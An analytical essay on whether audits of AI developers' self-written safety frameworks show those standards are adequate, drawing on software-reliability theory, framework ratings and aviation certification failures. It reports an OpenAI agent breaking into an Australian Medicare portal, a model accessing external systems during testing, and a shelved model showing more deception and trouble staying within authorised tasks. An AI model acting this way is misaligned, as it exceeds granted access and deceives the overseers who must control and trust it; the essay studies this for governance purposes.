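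An observer who already has good reasons to trust a program needs less testing, but most of the observer's confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the test. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. That person must believe the odds are roughly even before the test begins.

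Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure, or 114 years if running 10,000 copies at once. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough, because the remaining bugs become rarer and take longer to find. Extrapolating from experiments on six programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last bug that mattered in one of them would take 340,000 years.

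The aviation industry's guidelines for flight software included no numerical targets for software errors, because such low failure rates could not be measured with confidence. They described good practice and documentation instead. An auditor can check both, but Littlewood and Strigini thought they provided far less assurance than such systems need.

AI developers have the advantage that they can run many copies of a model through millions of test conversations before release. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can establish very low failure rates when they can run tests much faster than inputs would arrive in service. By the rule of three, three million tests without a harmful answer would put the rate of harmful answers below about one in a million. A model that had 100 million conversations a day could still give up to about 100 harmful answers daily.

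The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use, and a person trying to build a weapon does not choose questions at random. A thousand rewordings of the same question are also not a thousand independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses this problem for conventional software. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the most pessimistic forecast that a collection of starting assumptions allows. Methods like these protect against overconfidence, but they can't provide evidence about a hazard that no test covers.

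### Why successive AI models are not repeated trials

The calculations so far have treated releases as repeated trials with a constant chance of failure. Real releases are different systems, so a developer that cites its good record is arguing that its method has worked before and will work again. Littlewood and Strigini also examined this argument, assuming that each use of a method is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success. If all n trials have succeeded, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes in 20 trials, that is 21/22, which leaves about a 4.5% chance of failure.

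They thought even this was probably too optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way. Engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software were, or of how much a given difference should matter.

With frontier AI the differences matter a great deal, because each generation of models tends to be more capable than the last and companies keep giving models new tools and new work. Earlier models may have been harmless only because they were too weak to do much damage. Suppose none of the invented company's first ten models could have helped anyone make a biological weapon. None of those releases would have led to a biological disaster, with or without the virology exam, so they provide no evidence that the exam can detect a dangerous model. The exam isn't really tested until the company builds a model that is dangerous. The Atlantic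 record that reassured Chalmers had a similar weakness, since it came largely from ships smaller than the Titanic.

A developer could make its record more informative by changing less at a time. Littlewood and Strigini accept that in conventional engineering, a series of small improvements can justify growing trust if each version stays in service long enough to gather convincing statistics. They are more doubtful about software, where a fix may introduce a new fault. To rely on this argument, a frontier developer would have to make its releases much more alike and wait longer between them, which is hard in a race with competitors.

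### Can an adherence audit expose a weak standard indirectly?

Defenders of adherence audits can reply that an auditor learns more than whether the company followed its rules. To check the virology rule, the auditor has to ask what "appropriate safeguards" means, and may discover that nobody at the company can say. The test logs might show that the model scored 74 on the official run and 83 when an engineer reworded the questions. The record of the release meeting might show that it lasted ten minutes and that nobody asked why the threshold was 80. Such findings are evidence that the framework is weak, even if none of them is a breach of it.

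This reply has some support. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior management, and suggest that companies ask reviewers to point out commitments too vague to check. According to OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update, some of its expert testers said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and an auditor who interviewed them could have heard about it.

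Risktec's *Internal auditing of process safety* describes a survey about audits of process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial sites. A sizeable majority of respondents thought that audits offered more than supported self-assessment, largely because auditors uncover major hazards that the site did not know about. The survey records opinions rather than counts of hazards found, but it is a reason not to dismiss audits as paperwork.

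Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) analysed 44 reports on major accidents in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*. The failures they identified included audits that concentrated on paperwork over operations, and audits that were "failing silently", with auditors missing threats while praising the organisation's performance. These cases show that an auditor can examine an organisation's safety arrangements from the inside and still not notice that they are inadequate. They can't show how often audits fail, because the sample leaves out the disasters that auditors helped to prevent.

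One such case is the Buncefield oil depot in England, where petrol overflowed from a storage tank in 2005 and the vapour exploded, starting a fire that burned for five days. The Open University quotes the official report of 2011, which found that the site's systems for filling tanks were "both deficient and not properly followed", although they had been independently audited. So the standard was inadequate, the operator did not follow it, and the audits had corrected neither problem.

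The explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, which killed two workers in September 1998, is an even closer test of the reply. About six months earlier, an external team had reported that Esso was applying its safety management system successfully. Esso had planned a detailed hazard study of the part of the plant that later exploded, and budgeted for it every year from 1995 to 1998, but never carried it out. The Royal Commission thought it inconceivable that the study would not have revealed factors that contributed to the accident. An auditor who asked to see the study would have found that Esso had not kept its commitment and that nobody had properly analysed the dangers. So an adherence check can lead an auditor to a problem of adequacy, but only if the auditor asks the right question and follows up the answer.

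If an auditor mentions no such problems, that may be only weak evidence that the standard is adequate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a standard has an even chance of being inadequate, and that auditors report warning signs in 40% of audits against inadequate standards and 10% of audits against adequate ones. A report with warning signs raises the chance that the standard is inadequate from 50% to 80%. A report without them lowers it only to 40%, because under these assumptions auditors miss most inadequate standards.

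An auditor who raised no concerns would provide stronger evidence after interviewing sceptical staff and rerunning the exam with reworded questions than after only reading the company's summary. Outsiders therefore need to know what the auditor looked for. In Illinois, they will have to learn this from a report that the developer has redacted.

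## How good are the standards that AI developers write for themselves?

An adherence audit produces little evidence about whether the standard is good enough, so judging the frameworks requires examining them directly. Two nonprofits do this regularly. SaferAI scores the text of the frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices more broadly. Both have given low marks, though neither has measured how dangerous any company's models are.

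### What the ratings measure

For SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. One criterion is whether the company has stated the most risk it will accept in each area, for instance as a number of deaths for biological weapons. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for a framework that never mentions the subject to 100% for an exemplary one, and firm promises score higher than discretionary ones.

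Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had written on each criterion would score only 51%. It would score 75% on governance but 28% on risk analysis. Companies can borrow governance practices from banks or power stations, but methods for setting and justifying limits on AI risk may not exist yet. The invented company's choice of 80 as the pass mark in its virology exam falls under risk analysis, so even a company that wanted to justify such a number would find little to copy.

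The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in six areas, and the 37 indicators had no fixed weights. A company's overall grade depends on more than its framework, because only four indicators concern the companies' frameworks. Others cover benchmark scores, the treatment of whistleblowers, military work, and whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

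The table shows the five companies that both organisations rated, with the summer 2025 grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) for comparison. The numbers in brackets are averages on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | SaferAI score for framework, 2025 | Overall index grade, summer 2025 | Overall index grade, summer 2026 | Index grade for framework, summer 2026 |
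|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.10) | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) | C |
| xAI | 16% | D (1.23) | F (0.65) | D |

SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026, and the scores above predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February. The two sets of scores are also not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess frameworks. The institute's reviewers still do their own grading, and they rated Google DeepMind above Meta. Stelling and colleagues rated Meta slightly higher because its framework was more explicit about how it models risks and monitors its models after release.

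### What a low score shows

A low score from SaferAI shows that a framework omits things or words them loosely. The company may do more than it publishes, or less. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published that August, left those thresholds out.

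A high score would not show that a framework was adequate. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked only whether a company had made a commitment, not whether the commitment was good. The invented company would get credit for its measurable threshold even if 80 was too high.

The scores don't measure how much danger each company's models pose, either. DeepSeek and Mistral have published no framework, and the institute gave both an F. But a company whose models are well behind the best may pose less risk with no framework than a leading company does with a fairly good one. The index also relies mainly on public information, and its compilers have to assume that what companies report is true.

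The low scores do support the narrower conclusion that outsiders lack the information to tell whether the residual risk is acceptable. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify. The median score for safeguards against losing control of an AI system was 6%. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also faulted companies for lacking measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards.

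### Could an auditor find a breach?

The wording of three frameworks shows the standards an auditor would have to apply. The quotations below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* as Stelling and colleagues quote it.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
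|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an evaluation or stronger safeguards? | A new risk report is due "every 3-6 months". *An auditor could easily find a breach.* | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability. *A breach is clear only if OpenAI's own records put the model at that level.* | For AI research, the model is "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates. *A breach is hard to establish without a number.* |
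| What safeguard is sufficient? | For the lower biological and chemical threshold, filters "at least as robust as" the company's first ones. *An auditor could test this.* | The risks are "sufficiently minimized". *Only an extreme failure would be a clear breach.* | The company lists measures that its response "may include". *Leaving one out breaks nothing.* |
| When may the company depart from the rule or change it? | It may depart from the safeguards in a risk report if it will "track and report" noteworthy deviations. *Concealment would be a breach, but the deviation would not.* | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *An auditor could check whether there was such a rival.* | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates. *An auditor cannot tell whose approval was missing.* |

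Deadlines are the easiest part of a standard to check, but they may not matter much. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) discloses that in 2024 it finished one set three days late. It judged that the risk was minimal and extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed tests. That may well have been sensible, but the company responded to a very clear breach by relaxing the rule.

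It is harder to decide when an upgrade needs a new evaluation. In February 2026 Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which its model reasons for longer before answering, and critics objected that the company had published no new safety evaluations with it. A developer can argue that it is only running an already evaluated model in a new way, and critics can reply that users still get the added abilities. Stelling and colleagues found that Google's framework did not commit the company to publishing evaluation results, so not publishing them would not by itself have been a breach. To establish a breach, an auditor would need to know whether the framework required new tests for this kind of upgrade and whether Google had run them. Seven of the 12 frameworks said little or nothing about how improvements made after training affect the assessment of a model.

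Anthropic's wording on safeguards gives an auditor the most to check. A tester could attack the old and new filters with the same prompts and compare how many got through. But the test would only show that the new filters were no worse than the old ones, which might not be enough for a more capable model. OpenAI's standard depends largely on who decides that a risk is "sufficiently minimized". A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it mostly doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

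All three companies let their rivals' conduct influence some of their decisions. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* described OpenAI's version as a sign of growing competitive pressure. Google's framework lets the company justify a release by arguing that the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. The industry defends such clauses by arguing that fixed thresholds would penalise careful companies while careless ones carried on. But the clauses could let standards slip a little at a time. If five companies take turns releasing a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available, each can say it added only a little risk, but the fifth model is 61% riskier than the one they started from.

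An auditor may also check a different document from the one people argue about. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements, alongside a separate Preparedness Framework that OpenAI says may go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary. If a company designates the compliance document as its framework under the Illinois act, the auditor might have no reason to check the more demanding promises in the other one.

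### Anthropic's unilateral pause commitment

Anthropic provides the clearest example of a developer changing a standard that bound it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. If those measures were not ready in time, Anthropic would have to pause, whatever its competitors did. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced this commitment with two lists: what it plans to do regardless of other companies, and what the whole industry ought to do. The measures on the second list are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

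The old commitment had an exception. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Some of the safeguards required at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic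 cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. Its main argument was that if a careful developer paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

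Some commitments to delay remain. They apply once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

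Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. For cases outside these commitments, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" a pause. Yet a close race puts a company under the most pressure to release a model before its safeguards are ready.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the weakening of such pledges a "moving goalpost" and made the same complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place. The institute also pointed out that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all expressed support for a possible pause, but only if other companies stopped too. Under that condition, no company will pause if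 each waits for the others to do so first.

The sharpest criticism came on 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, in a statement organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, so they probably did not all object for the same reason.

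The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, assessed the change more favourably. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concluded that honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments that the company would not follow in practice, but that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. Anthropic explained the change at length, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with xAI and Google DeepMind, which had weakened parts of their frameworks without clear justification. The new policy also requires regular public reports on the risk that remains after safeguards, with outside review in some cases.

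GovAI is right that a promise nobody intends to keep is worth little. But the change also altered what passing an audit would mean. A release that broke the policy in January 2026 could comply with it in March, and an auditor using the version in force at the time would be right in both cases. Readers would have to compare the two versions to learn that the March standard was weaker.

The timing is consistent with either view of the company's motives. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. The company says it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. A sceptic would say that it moved the threshold as its models approached it.

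### When an internal standard stopped a release

Developers sometimes hold back a model because it falls short of their own standards. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

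This is evidence that a company's own standard can override its release schedule. It is weaker evidence that the standard was set at the right level, because outsiders do not know how badly the model did or how bad a result OpenAI would have accepted. The company also had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready in November, so it may have lost little by holding back the earlier model. A company's decision to hold back a model it could not soon replace would be stronger evidence.

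The standard that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra may not have been in the published framework, either. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 version, listed sandbagging and "Undermining Safeguards" among the subjects for which the company was still developing threat models and evaluations. If that was still true in September 2026, OpenAI could perhaps have released the model and passed an audit against the framework. An internal standard stricter than the published one makes the public safer, but the company can relax it without telling anyone.

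Another episode, a month earlier, did involve a published threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI was cautious in acting before it had proof, but AI Lab Watch had noted that the framework did not yet specify how to respond to Critical capabilities.

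On 18 August OpenAI said that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules. The threshold in OpenAI's safety framework may not have been the only reason for the pause, because an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing.

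### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

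It is unclear from the public record whether OpenAI broke its own framework. The most relevant rule is that the company does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. According to AI Lab Watch, cyberattack capability was the only category in the framework that triggered safeguards against a model acting against its developers' wishes. An auditor would therefore have to establish whether OpenAI had rated the model behind the agent as High for cyberattacks, and whether the agent counted as deployed. If both were true, the break-in would suggest that the safeguards had failed. OpenAI could still reply that the framework concerns severe harm and that this incident caused very little harm.

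The stricter rule for Critical models probably did not apply, since OpenAI did not announce until August that it could not rule out that level for Astra. It is also unclear whether the framework required the company to tell the Australian government. In its July index, the Future of Life Institute was still urging OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold, and to evaluate the risks of using models internally before it uses them widely.

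If no rule applied, the framework had omitted a hazard. An agent that enters a computer system without permission does on a small scale what the rules on loss of control are meant to prevent, even if it causes little damage. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI followed its framework could have examined the company's conduct that June and correctly reported no breach.

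## How does aviation handle a certification standard that proves inadequate?

A new type of airliner needs a type certificate before airlines can carry passengers on it. In the United States, this is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of the design. Most of the work of getting one is showing, rule by rule, that the aircraft meets the FAA's airworthiness standards. The FAA writes these standards, whereas AI developers write their own, but the FAA's have also turned out to be inadequate, sometimes after hundreds of deaths. The American system has two safeguards against inadequate standards before the FAA issues a certificate and two afterwards.

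### Before the certificate

An airliner design can meet every standard and still be denied a certificate. Section 21.21 of the aviation regulations, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules), requires the FAA to make two findings. The first is that the design meets the applicable requirements, or that other factors make up for any it misses. The second is that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe" for its category. This second finding, which the Illinois auditor has no duty to make, gives an FAA engineer legal grounds to object to a compliant design that the engineer thinks is dangerous.

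The unsafe-feature finding helps only if someone notices the danger. Section 21.21 does not explain how to look for unsafe features, and the applicant supplies the design, test reports and calculations that the FAA examines.

Under Section 21.16, federal law requires FAA officials to judge whether the existing standards are adequate for a design. If the standards are not "adequate or appropriate" because the design has a novel or unusual feature, the FAA prescribes special conditions, which are extra standards for that design. These must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules.

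But the American rule, section 21.16, applies only in cases of novelty, so it does not cover an ordinary part whose standard has always been too weak. The British equivalent is broader. Under the CAA's *21.B.75 Special conditions*, the regulator must also write special conditions when experience with similar products, or a newly identified hazard, shows that unsafe conditions may develop.

### After the certificate

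An applicant normally has to meet the standards in force on the day it applies, and an application for an airliner stays valid for five years or more. This spares manufacturers from redesigning an aircraft every time a rule changes. It also means a better standard doesn't automatically reach aircraft already flying, or even some still being designed.

The FAA can address unsafe aircraft it has already certified with an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order about a particular product. According to the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the agency issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. This applies even if the design met every standard when the FAA certified it. A directive can require inspections, repairs or limits on use, and an operator who ignores it breaks the law on every flight. The FAA's *Airworthiness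 Directives (ADs)* explains that manufacturers must tell the agency about defects they discover and develop design changes to correct unsafe conditions.

The FAA may be slow to admit that its own standard was at fault, so a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, and moved it out in 1974. Accidents may reveal deficiencies in the transport system that the department oversees. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes the reasoning that no agency could investigate accidents properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from any other.

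The NTSB can only recommend changes. By August 2024, it had closed more than 12,700 recommendations, and recipients had carried out 82% of them. That is a good record, although the figure excludes recommendations still open and counts small and large changes equally.

### Swissair 111 and the Bunsen burner

Swissair Flight 111 left New York for Geneva on 2 September 1998 with 229 people on board. About 53 minutes into the flight, a fire was spreading out of sight above the ceiling of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. The pilots smelled something unusual but concluded that it came from the air conditioning. About 21 minutes after they first noticed the smell, the aircraft crashed into the sea off Nova Scotia, killing everyone on board.

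The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003* concluded that the fire most likely began with an electrical arc from damaged wiring. The first thing to catch fire was probably the cover of the insulation blankets that line the fuselage, a thin metal-coated plastic film often called metallised Mylar. The blankets had passed the required test. In October 1998 Boeing's *Background Information on Insulation Blankets* stated that all the insulation coverings Boeing and McDonnell Douglas used met the applicable FAA flammability requirements, which was correct, as the Belfast surveyors' "Yes" had been.

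In the old test, a technician held a Bunsen burner flame to a hanging strip of material for 12 seconds, removed it, and measured how far and how long the strip kept burning. The results were averages over at least three samples. A thin film tends to shrink away from a flame, which can keep it from catching fire. But an electrical arc can exceed 5,500°C, and it is so sudden and concentrated that the film may ignite before it can shrink. In the Canadian investigators' experiments, arcs sometimes ignited the blankets at the first strike and sometimes failed to ignite them even after many attempts. Once a blanket caught fire, the flame could spread up and across both faces.

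The test also covered only the insulation and its cover together, without the tape and fasteners that held the blankets in place. The investigators found that splicing tape and hook-and-loop fasteners had helped the fire spread.

The FAA regarded fires in flight as rare and had focused most of its research on fires after a crash, when burning fuel outside the aircraft can set the cabin alight before passengers escape. It therefore applied its strictest standards to large surfaces inside the cabin, such as walls and ceilings. Some hidden materials could pass even if they kept burning, as long as the flame spread slowly enough. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada listed the inadequate flammability standards first among the causes and contributing factors.

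There had been warnings before the crash. *Aircraft Thermal Acoustical Insulation Systems*, an FAA presentation by Cahill, mentions earlier incidents in China, Italy, Copenhagen and the United States. After fires on the ground involving MD-80s and MD-11s, McDonnell Douglas decided in 1994 that wider tests than the FAA's would give a better picture of how insulation burns. It stopped using metallised Mylar in new aircraft and in September 1996 advised airlines to replace the old blankets at the earliest practical maintenance visit. This was not an FAA order, and the aircraft that crashed two years later still had the old blankets.

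The FAA announced on 14 October 1998, six weeks after the crash, that its test criteria were inadequate. The FAA's *Improved Flammability Standards for Thermal/Acoustic Insulation Materials Used in Transport Category Airplanes* (2003) set out a replacement test, which heats the sample with a radiant panel as well as a flame. The panel's heat makes it harder for a material to pass just by shrinking away from the flame.

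| | Old test | 2003 test |
|---|---|---|
| Source of heat | Bunsen burner | Radiant heat and a propane flame |
| Exposure to the flame | 12 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Furthest the fire may spread | 20 cm, on average | 5 cm |
| Longest the sample may burn afterwards | 15 seconds, on average | 3 seconds, for every sample |

New airliners had to pass the first new test starting in September 2005, seven years after the crash. A second new test, which measures how long insulation keeps out a fire burning outside the aircraft, became compulsory in September 2009 for new airliners with 20 or more seats, according to the FAA's *Materials*.

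Correcting the standard left the aircraft already in service unchanged. The FAA first discussed replacing the insulation in nearly every American airliner. According to CBS News, the agency dropped the idea because research showed that most existing insulation passed the new test or only narrowly failed it. It instead proposed an order that applied to about 700 aircraft with metallised Mylar insulation, and gave airlines four years to comply. In May 2000 it issued the final directives, which made McDonnell Douglas's 1996 advice compulsory.

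The Canadian board wanted regulators to test every insulation material in use. The FAA never tested them all, but its tests of materials in service showed that another widely used covering, AN-26, failed badly, and the agency ordered its removal too. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Reassessment of the Response to TSB Recommendation A99-08* records more than 20 years of correspondence about the rest. Canada's transport department replied that testing everything was impractical. The board rated the response only partly satisfactory until 2020, when it decided the remaining risk was low enough and closed the file.

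The investigation also found weaknesses in the checking. A contractor with delegated authority had approved the installation of the aircraft's entertainment system, and the FAA had not ensured that the contractor's staff knew enough about the MD-11's electrical power. One of the entertainment system's cables had arced near where the fire probably began, although investigators could not establish that this arc started it. Better checking might have produced safer wiring, but the blankets would still have met the certification standard.

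### Special conditions for the Boeing 787's batteries

When Boeing designed the 787, it chose large lithium-ion batteries, which the FAA's existing battery rules did not address. These batteries can suffer thermal runaway, in which an overheating cell's chemical reactions speed up and produce more heat. The FAA recognised the danger and in 2007 issued special conditions that required Boeing, among other things, to design the batteries so that self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure could not occur.

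On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston, after the passengers had left. Nine days later, a battery on an All Nippon Airways 787 failed during a flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. Nobody died in either incident.

Boeing had predicted that a 787 battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. That February, the NTSB's chair, Deborah Hersman, pointed out that there had been two serious failures in fewer than 100,000 hours, which is more than 200 times the predicted rate. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two or more failures in 100,000 hours would have been about 1 in 20,000, so the prediction was almost certainly wrong.

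According to the NTSB's 2014 report on the Boston fire, Boeing had considered a short circuit inside a single cell, but assumed that at worst the cell would release smoke and that the heat would not spread to neighbouring cells. In Boston, it spread. The NTSB blamed Boeing for not designing against the most severe effects of an internal short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing the deficiency during certification.

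This case is harder to classify than Swissair 111. The special conditions identified the right hazard and set a demanding goal, so in that sense the standard was sound. But the FAA accepted weak tests and analysis as proof that Boeing had met it. Relying on the invented virology exam to show that a model is safe would be a similar mistake.

The FAA responded much faster than it had over the insulation. On 16 January, the day of the second failure, it issued an emergency airworthiness directive that grounded the American 787s, and regulators elsewhere grounded the rest. Investigators did not yet know why the cells had failed, but Boeing's solution, which the FAA approved in April, did not depend on knowing the cause. Boeing put more insulation between the cells and enclosed each battery in a steel box that vented outside the aircraft. When a cell failed on another 787 in Tokyo in January 2014,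 the failure did not spread through the battery.

### The 737 MAX and the response of its pilots

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

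MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down. The pilots could correct this with switches on the control column, but five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could push the nose down again.

A false reading from one sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and killed 189 people. The same thing happened on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157.

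#### An assumption that FAA guidance allowed

Under FAA guidance, the more serious a failure's effects, the rarer it must be. A catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. The requirements for a "major" failure are much weaker, with a limit of about once in 100,000 hours. Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, so MCAS could depend on a single sensor.

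That classification rested on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem quickly, pull back on the control column, correct the stabiliser and, if necessary, switch off its motor. According to the House of Representatives transport committee's final 2020 report, federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. If they took much longer, the same failure could be catastrophic, and a design with one sensor would be unacceptable.

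In September 2019 the NTSB reported on how Boeing had tested the assumption. Boeing had moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would and observed how pilots coped, but it had not simulated the faulty sensor that would cause this in practice. On the real flights, the false reading also made the control column shake, which warns of an approaching stall, and set off airspeed and altitude alerts. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first while the nose kept dropping. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers account for all the alerts a failure could produce, and that the FAA develop better ways to check assumptions about pilots.

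The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported the following month. It noted that Boeing had used the stabiliser to change how the controls felt to the pilot, a use the regulations were not written for. The panel thought the FAA's technical staff would probably have required further analysis if they had fully understood MCAS. The FAA uses such analysis to decide how its rules apply to an unusual feature, and the result can be special conditions. But the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, and nobody had evaluated the function as a whole.

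#### Information that Boeing withheld

Boeing also kept important information from the FAA, so better guidance would not have solved the whole problem. Early in development, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser slightly, but Boeing later extended it to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser much further. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. As a result, neither the FAA's training requirements nor US airlines' manuals mentioned MCAS.

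The House committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. The four-second assumption was a weakness in the guidance, but Boeing had evidence against it years before the first crash.

The two failures made each other worse. The guidance let Boeing justify its design without a realistic simulation, and because Boeing did not share its worst test results, the FAA lacked a reason to question the guidance. A regulator that makes its own finding on safety, as section 21.21 requires, can still be wrong without the company's worst test results. Anyone judging an AI framework would need the equivalent results.

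#### Why the aircraft kept flying

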